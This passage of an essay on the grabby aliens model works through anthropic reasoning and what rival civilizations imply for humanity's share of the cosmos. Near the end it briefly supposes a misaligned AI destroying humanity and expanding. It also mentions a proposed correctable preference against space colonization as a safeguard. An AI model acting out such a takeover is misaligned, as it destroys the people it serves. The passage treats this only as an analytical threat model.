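The conclusion may not follow even with Hanson and colleagues' choice of observers. Tristan Cook reran the argument in *Replicating and extending the grabby aliens model* (Center on Long-Term Risk, 2022), putting prior probabilities on eight unknowns, including the number and difficulty of the hard steps and the longest time that any planet stays habitable. The SSA update then favours combinations in which a typical civilization at our stage would, like us, start 13.8 billion years after the Big Bang, on a planet 4.5 billion years into a habitable life of about 5.5 billion, and see no other civilizations.

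The result is about 85 percent confidence that there are no grabby civilizations in our future light cone, ranging from 64 percent with the prior most favourable to life to 92 percent with the least favourable. Under SIA, the same model makes rivals almost certain. If no planet stays habitable much longer than Earth, advanced life stops appearing fairly soon after stars stop forming, so our date is unremarkable even in an empty universe and the deadline isn't needed to explain it.

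Cook also argues that the original paper switches comparison groups. It estimates $n$ by comparing Earth with other planets that last about 5 billion years, but bases its earliness puzzle on a comparison of humanity with all civilizations on all planets. If you use the first group throughout, humanity is no longer very early, because all life on such planets appears within the next 50 billion years or so. Using the second group throughout makes a high $n$ hard to believe. Suppose that half of all planets last 5 billion years and half last 100 billion. A civilization then has a 1 in 21 chance of being on a short-lived planet if there is one hard step, but only a 1 in 64 million chance if there are six.

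Hanson replied in *Cook's Critique of Our Earliness Argument*, on Overcoming Bias, that this restates the puzzle. Without a deadline, you have to give up either the many hard steps or the long-lived planets, as the original paper had said. With a deadline, long-lived planets lose their enormous advantage, because the fronts arrive before the extra time can make a difference. Only a weaker effect remains, from long-lived planets being more numerous by a factor of ten for every hundredfold increase in the maximum lifetime.

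Hanson also objects to Cook's priors, which put the median for the longest habitable lifetime at about 10 billion years, although the median planet lasts 5,000 billion. But the 5,000 billion figure is relevant only if planets stay habitable for as long as their stars shine, which is disputed. Planets close enough to a red dwarf to have liquid water may always keep one face turned towards it, and they are exposed to its flares. Some astronomers think complex life could survive there anyway.

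According to the summary of Cook's report, the SSA result reverses if we are certain that planets of longer-lived stars can support advanced life. The appendices show a weaker effect. With broad priors and a maximum lifetime of at least 30 billion years, the probability under SSA that humanity is alone in the observable universe is still 59 percent. This falls to 40 percent only if we update on the fact that we are not inside a grabby domain, rather than on the stronger observation that we can't see one. In another run, Cook gave lifetimes under 10 billion years a prior probability of 0.3 percent. The update raised this to 55 percent, and the probability that humanity is alone was 58 percent.

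Hanson's reply shows that a deadline can explain our date, but not that it is the better explanation. Judging by Cook's numbers, the odds that it is are roughly even under SSA, even for someone who strongly believes in long-lived planets.

The puzzle of humanity's early date depends more on red dwarfs than on the number of hard steps. A commenter on Overcoming Bias pointed out that some steps in Earth's history may have had to wait for oxygen to build up in the air. Such steps could have happened late without being improbable, so there could be only one hard step, or even none. But if small stars are as hospitable as large ones and their planets last for trillions of years, humanity looks early even with a single hard step.

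### Expanders that nobody would notice

The model allows for any number of civilizations that stay at home. At $n=6$, they would have to outnumber grabby civilizations by more than 10,000 to 1 for us to expect even one in our galaxy's past. For us to expect one to be active there now, the ratio would have to exceed 10 million to 1, assuming that each lasts a million years. If humanity is typical, ratios this high also mean that it has only a tiny chance of becoming grabby. Hanson and colleagues therefore see a conflict between optimism about humanity's future and optimism about finding aliens nearby.

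Civilizations that expand quietly are a bigger problem for the speed estimate, which assumes that expansion is easy to see. Ivliev (2026), in *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter*, argues that AI-run industry would probably spread through small, mostly dormant probes that use little local material and give off little heat. A probe might weigh 10 kilograms and travel at 1 percent of light speed. Searches for galaxies that glow with waste heat would miss such a civilization. An expander might also hide for strategic reasons, since visible engineering reveals the location of resources to others and may look like a threat. If expansion is quiet, an empty-looking sky is much weaker evidence that nobody is expanding within view.

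Hanson and colleagues partly anticipated this. If alien domains look only slightly different from untouched space, but we would still notice living inside one, the speed estimate fails and the rest of the model stands. They suggest that astronomers look for faint circular borders in the sky. The predicted contact dates and shares of lone reach also hardly depend on the speed estimate.

The reply works only for quiet expanders that still prevent new civilizations from arising. An expander that leaves young civilizations alone sets no deadline for civilizations to appear, so it can't explain why we are early. It would also compete less for the cosmic endowment, because probes like Ivliev's would leave most of each galaxy's matter unused. Their owners might not let a newcomer take that matter, though.

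## Estimates of humanity's share, and what others would take in its absence

Under SIA, humanity almost certainly has rivals, whether or not it is early. The reasoning is the same as in Kipping's model. SIA favours hypotheses in which civilizations are common, but our empty surroundings limit how common they can be, which leaves a fairly narrow range for their frequency.

### Combining SIA with an empty galaxy

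Lukas Finnveden worked this out in 2019, and Cook's report for the Center on Long-Term Risk later reproduced the main result. Suppose a fraction $f$ of Earth-like planets produces an expanding civilization, and that $N$ such planets were near enough and old enough for a civilization from any of them to have reached us by now. The chance that none did is about $e^{-fN}$. If the proportion of civilizations that go on to expand is fixed, the number of observers like us is proportional to $f$. SIA then gives

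$$P(f \mid \text{we exist, nobody came}) \propto P(f)\cdot f\cdot e^{-fN}.$$

Most of the probability ends up near $f = 1/N$, and the prior $P(f)$ has little effect. Finnveden's prior for the origin of life had a standard deviation of 50 powers of ten and was deliberately centred on life being rare, but the result was still a narrow peak.

Finnveden then simulated the expansion of civilizations among 100,000 points, each representing a group of galaxies. Probes travelled at 80 percent of light speed and regained that speed every 300 million years. At the median value of $f$, probes from Earth arrived first in only 0.5 percent of the space they could reach. The average over all values of $f$ was 4.7 percent, because Earth gets far more in the less likely cases where it has few rivals. In expectation, other civilizations therefore reach about 95 percent of that space first.

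In the simulation, if humanity did not expand, other civilizations would eventually reach 64 percent of the space humanity would have taken, and the other 36 percent would stay empty. (Finnveden rounds the 36 percent to 30 in his summary.) About 1.7 percent of the reachable universe is therefore space that only humanity would use.

The assumed speed of probes makes almost no difference as long as they keep regaining the speed they lose. Faster probes could have reached us from a larger volume, so their absence is stronger evidence that civilizations are rare, which exactly offsets the extra reach. Timing matters more. In our absence, others would have taken 49 percent of Earth's share if habitable planets formed early and civilizations evolved quickly, and 81 percent if both happened late.

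Olson's *On the Likelihood of Observing Extragalactic Civilizations* (2020) reached much the same result with a formula. In the model, the fraction of space still empty today is $e^{-x}$, where $x$ is the appearance rate times speed cubed times a constant. If the prior on $x$ gives equal weight to every power of ten, SIA turns it into the distribution $P(x)=e^{-x}$. The saturated fraction is then equally likely to take any value from 0 to 100 percent, with an average of one half.

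The chance that at least one expanding civilization is visible from Earth works out to $1-v^3$, where $v$ is the expansion speed as a fraction of light speed. That is 88 percent at half light speed, 49 percent at 0.8 and 27 percent at 0.9. The formula does not depend on the history of planet formation or the limits of the prior.

If expansion is fast, most of space fills up later, whatever fraction is full today. In Olson's model $x$ grows 164-fold between now and the far future, so a universe that is 1 percent full today ends up about 80 percent full. If astronomers searched the whole sky and found nobody, the expected fraction of space that stays empty forever would be 1.2 percent for expansion at 0.8 of light speed, 4.7 percent at half light speed, and 86 percent at a tenth of light speed. Finnveden's 1.7 percent is close to the 1.2 percent figure, which is reassuring, although both calculations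 rest on SIA.

### What SIA predicts about humanity

SIA also has uncomfortable consequences for our own prospects. Olson and Ord (2021), in *Implications of a search for intergalactic civilizations*, applied it to the fraction $q$ of civilizations at our stage that go on to expand, and to the speed $v$ at which they do so. The updates are

$$P(q)\to \frac{P(q)}{q},\qquad P(v)\to\frac{P(v)}{v^3},$$

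rescaled so that the probabilities sum to one. When few civilizations expand, or they expand slowly, more room is left for civilizations like ours to arise. Someone who began with even odds between a top speed of 10 percent of light speed and one of 90 percent should become 99.9 percent confident in the lower speed. Someone torn between a 50 percent chance of expanding and a 0.1 percent chance should favour the second by 500 to 1.

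A low $q$ could have a harmless cause, such as a widespread preference for staying at home. But if a civilization must first survive and then choose to expand, the same update applies separately to the probability of each step. Olson and Ord conclude that SIA raises the estimated probability of every independent risk that all young civilizations face, including extinction.

They suggest a test based on how fast probes could travel. Breakthrough Starshot, a project to design interstellar probes, aims for 20 percent of light speed. If much higher speeds come to look practical, that would count against SIA and its pessimism about survival. A sky survey that finds nobody weakens this test, because it undoes most of the prediction about speed. By their formula, such a survey would cut the odds in the example from 729 to 1 down to about 7 to 1, even if it could detect only a tenth of the visible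 civilizations. Nobody knows what fraction existing surveys could have detected. No survey affects the prediction about $q$, which would be reversed only once humanity had begun to expand.

### Is SIA too confident?

The best-known objection to SIA is a thought experiment called the presumptuous philosopher. Physicists have two equally well-supported theories, one of which implies a trillion times as many observers as the other. They are about to run an experiment to decide between them when a philosopher tells them not to bother, because SIA already favours the larger universe by a trillion to one. Most people think philosophical argument alone should not justify that much confidence.

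Olson sees a milder form of the problem in the expansion model. SIA doesn't predict enormous numbers of civilizations there, because the empty galaxy rules them out. But it narrows the prior from possibly more than a hundred powers of ten to about three, using hardly any astronomy. Olson calls SIA the weakest link in the argument.

Defenders of SIA reply that SSA is just as presumptuous in other cases. Suppose you learn that you are among the first observers, who would exist under either theory. SIA now gives even odds, while SSA favours the small universe by a trillion to one. This is the same reasoning as in the Doomsday argument. The LessWrong post *The Unpresumptuous Philosopher* concludes that extreme confidence can't be a reason to prefer SSA. In *Alternatives to the self-indication assumption are doomed* (2024), Adelstein argues that anyone who rejects SIA has to accept the Doomsday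 argument and some even stranger conclusions.

These replies work against SSA, but they don't make the confidence that SIA implies more believable. Ord worked out SIA's consequences with Olson, yet in a 2023 exchange quoted in *Longtermist implications of aliens Space-Faring Civilizations*, he wrote that we are more likely to be alone in the region we can affect.

A more modest argument treats humanity as a single data point. In *Implications of the Pessimistic Lower Limit on the Drake Equation*, Baak and Snoek (2026) use the existence of at least one communicating civilization in the observable universe to set a lower limit on the expected number. If the expected number were below 0.051, the chance of even one existing would be below 5 percent, so they take 0.051 as the lower limit at 95 percent confidence. If the expected number is 1, there is a 42 percent chance that others exist besides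 us.

The calculation depends on Daniel Whitmire's disputed claim that our existence is evidence about how easily life arises. Whitmire argues that we should ask how probable life on Earth was before it appeared, just as we would judge a coin by how probable a run of heads was before the tosses. Baak and Snoek use the observable universe instead of our galaxy because a larger region gives a more cautious limit. This choice is also a problem, because space probably extends far beyond what we can observe, and a region a thousand times larger would make the limit per unit of volume a thousand times lower.

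Even taken at face value, the limit is only about 0.002 civilizations per volume the size of the reachable universe. It also counts civilizations that are currently sending detectable signals, rather than those that expand. The limit helps rule out theories in which humanity is a near-impossible fluke, but it doesn't show that anyone else will compete for the cosmic endowment.

### Two sample worlds

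Cook's model gives about 85 percent confidence under SSA that we have no rivals, but under SIA it gives a probability of less than 0.1 percent that humanity is alone in the observable universe. Cook describes two of the simulated worlds in detail: the one that fits our observations best out of a million random draws, and one of the kind that matters most to someone who weighs worlds by the resources at stake.

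| | Best fit to observations | High stakes |
|---|---|---|
| Grabby civilizations per observable-universe volume | 7,000 | 150 |
| Same, per reachable-universe volume | about 300 | about 7 |
| Fraction of civilizations like ours that expand | 2.5% | 90% |
| Expansion speed (fraction of light speed) | 0.8 | 0.85 |
| Earth's share of our future light cone | 0.1% | 31% |
| Median wait until a rival is visible (billion years) | 1.5 | 20 |

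The second weighting comes from *anthropic decision theory*, which Stuart Armstrong developed. It leaves the prior probabilities alone and changes how you count the effects of a choice. In a large enough universe there are exact copies of you, and whatever you decide, they decide too. You should therefore choose as if for all of them at once. For someone who wants to maximise the total amount of good, the weight of a world is

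$$\text{prior} \times \text{copies in civilizations that expand} \times \text{volume each one gets}.$$

In the second world, a copy's civilization is 36 times as likely to expand and gets 310 times as much space, so that world has as much weight as the first even with only 1/11,000 as many copies of us. The typical world under this weighting has about 40 grabby civilizations per reachable-universe volume. Rivals therefore remain very likely, but Earth gets far more space than SIA alone would suggest.

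The same weighting cancels the two updates that Olson and Ord found. If only one civilization in a thousand expands, there can be a thousand times as many copies of us, but each has a thousandth of the chance of expanding. Slower expansion also leaves room for more copies, but it shrinks each one's territory by the same factor. Someone who bases decisions on the total at stake across all copies can therefore accept the pessimistic forecasts under SIA without changing their plans much.

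### What others would recover

If humanity never expanded, other civilizations might still use much of its share of the territory. Riché, a researcher who writes about what alien civilizations imply for long-term priorities, estimates from Cook's results that others would recover 84 percent of that share. Finnveden's simulation gives a more conservative 64 percent. Riché got the higher figure by measuring areas on one of Cook's published graphs, so its last digit is unreliable.

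Different treatments of timing may explain much of the gap. Finnveden's 64 percent assumes one history of planet formation. The estimate is 81 percent for a history in which planets form later. That history gets about 7.5 times as much weight once you count copies and resources, because more civilizations arise around now and each gets more space.

Riché finds that the estimate falls sharply under purely causal decision theory, which counts only what your own act causes and ignores your copies. Under that theory, worlds get no extra weight for containing many civilizations like ours. The priors give a lot of weight to life being rare, and Earth's territory is largest in worlds where it is alone. Others would recover at most 50 percent with Cook's inputs and at most 1 percent with Finnveden's.

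But causal decision theory combined with SIA gives exactly the same weights as anthropic decision theory. SIA already makes worlds with many copies more probable, and a causal decision theorist multiplies that probability by the territory Earth would get. The 84 percent disappears only for someone who rejects SIA and also ignores copies when making decisions.

Two smaller corrections work in opposite directions. Earth will stay habitable for another billion years or more, so another intelligent species might evolve here and expand after humanity was gone. That would raise the recovered share, even in a universe with no aliens. But some stars would burn out before a later civilization reached them. Riché's rough allowance for this lowers the estimate from 84 percent to 79.

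### Whether others' use would be as good

How much this should reduce the priority of preventing extinction depends on how good or bad others' use of the resources would be. If they would take a fraction $r$ of humanity's share in its absence, and a galaxy they use is worth $a$ times as much as one humanity uses, then humanity's expansion adds $1-ra$ times the value it would add in an empty universe.

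| Value of others' use, relative to ours | 64% recovered | 84% recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Equally good | 36% | 16% |
| Half as good | 68% | 58% |
| Worthless | 100% | 100% |
| As bad as ours is good | 164% | 184% |

Someone who expects human expansion to do more harm than good could still prefer it to humanity not expanding, if other civilizations would do more than about 1.2 to 1.6 times as much harm with the same resources.

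Nobody has good evidence about $a$. If morality has no objective basis, we should expect descendants of humans to share more of our values than aliens do. But all civilizations capable of expanding may have needed similar habits of cooperation, and perhaps similar values. Humanity's own moral record is mixed, since humans have extended moral concern well beyond their own tribes but have also built factory farms. *Longtermist implications of aliens Space-Faring Civilizations*, Riché's introduction to the subject, assumes that humanity is nothing special and other civilizations would do about as well. That is a reasonable default, but $a$ is too uncertain to justify setting priorities from the table's first row alone.

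If it does hold, Riché advises giving much less weight to preventing extinction from nuclear war or engineered diseases, at least where the reason is the far future. The reasons that concern people alive today are unaffected. Riché would put more effort into making sure that whatever expands from Earth has good values, since other civilizations can't make up for bad ones.

AI is a special case because it could destroy humanity and then expand. Cook models such a system as a grabby civilization. It would use Earth's share for its own goals, leaving aliens no more than they would have had if humanity's descendants had expanded. An AI catastrophe would therefore change who uses the resources, and the 84 percent discount does not apply to it. As a "Plan B" in case alignment fails, Riché suggests giving early AI systems an active preference against colonizing space. Developers could remove it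 later if the systems turned out to accept correction. It is an open question whether such a preference would survive in a system whose other goals had gone wrong.

### After contact

In *What Is At Stake?*, Hanson argues that humanity can still affect two things despite having rivals. The first is the lives of our descendants until they meet aliens, in roughly a billion years, give or take a factor of ten. The second is the mix of cultures after that, when hundreds of civilizations or more may be in contact. Survival would then matter less than having something that others want to copy or can be made to copy. Hanson bases this argument on how early humanity appeared, so anyone who explains that earliness by short-lived planets needs SIA or some other reason to expect to meet aliens.

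Contact could also mean war. In Cook's toy model of conflict, all the civilizations in our future light cone fight for the whole of it, and each one's chance of winning is proportional to its territory. The winner gets everything it could have reached alone, and the rest lose everything. Since no civilization could have reached the whole light cone alone, some of the territory is lost to everyone. In a full universe where civilizations expand at 80 percent of light speed, fighting halves the territory each can expect to get. Cook finds that if war is likely enough, someone maximising total good should act as if there were no rivals, because worlds without rivals have more at stake. The size of this effect is doubtful because the printed formula gives Earth a winning chance above 100 percent when fewer than about one civilization arises per reachable-universe volume. Unless the code caps that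 chance, this gives worlds without rivals too much weight.

The possibility of trade can be a reason to act as if other civilizations exist. For example, one civilization might trade with another to get it to use some equivalent of anaesthetic on minds it would otherwise let suffer. Cook's second toy model considers someone who cares about average welfare, and who would normally act as if humanity were alone because its choices affect the average most in that case. Each possible trade has a random rate of return. In one version, 37 percent of trades are worth making and 14 percent at least double the resources put in. In a more optimistic version, 90 percent are worth making and 82 percent at least double the resources. If returns are high enough, even this person should act as if rivals exist, because Earth could then influence the rivals' resources as well as its own.

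Both models are too simple to predict what would happen, and any meeting is probably hundreds of millions of years away. Cook thinks the subject matters now because humanity may hand control to an advanced AI whose values, decision theory and commitments then stay fixed. The AI's designers could determine how Earth's civilization treats others long before it meets any.
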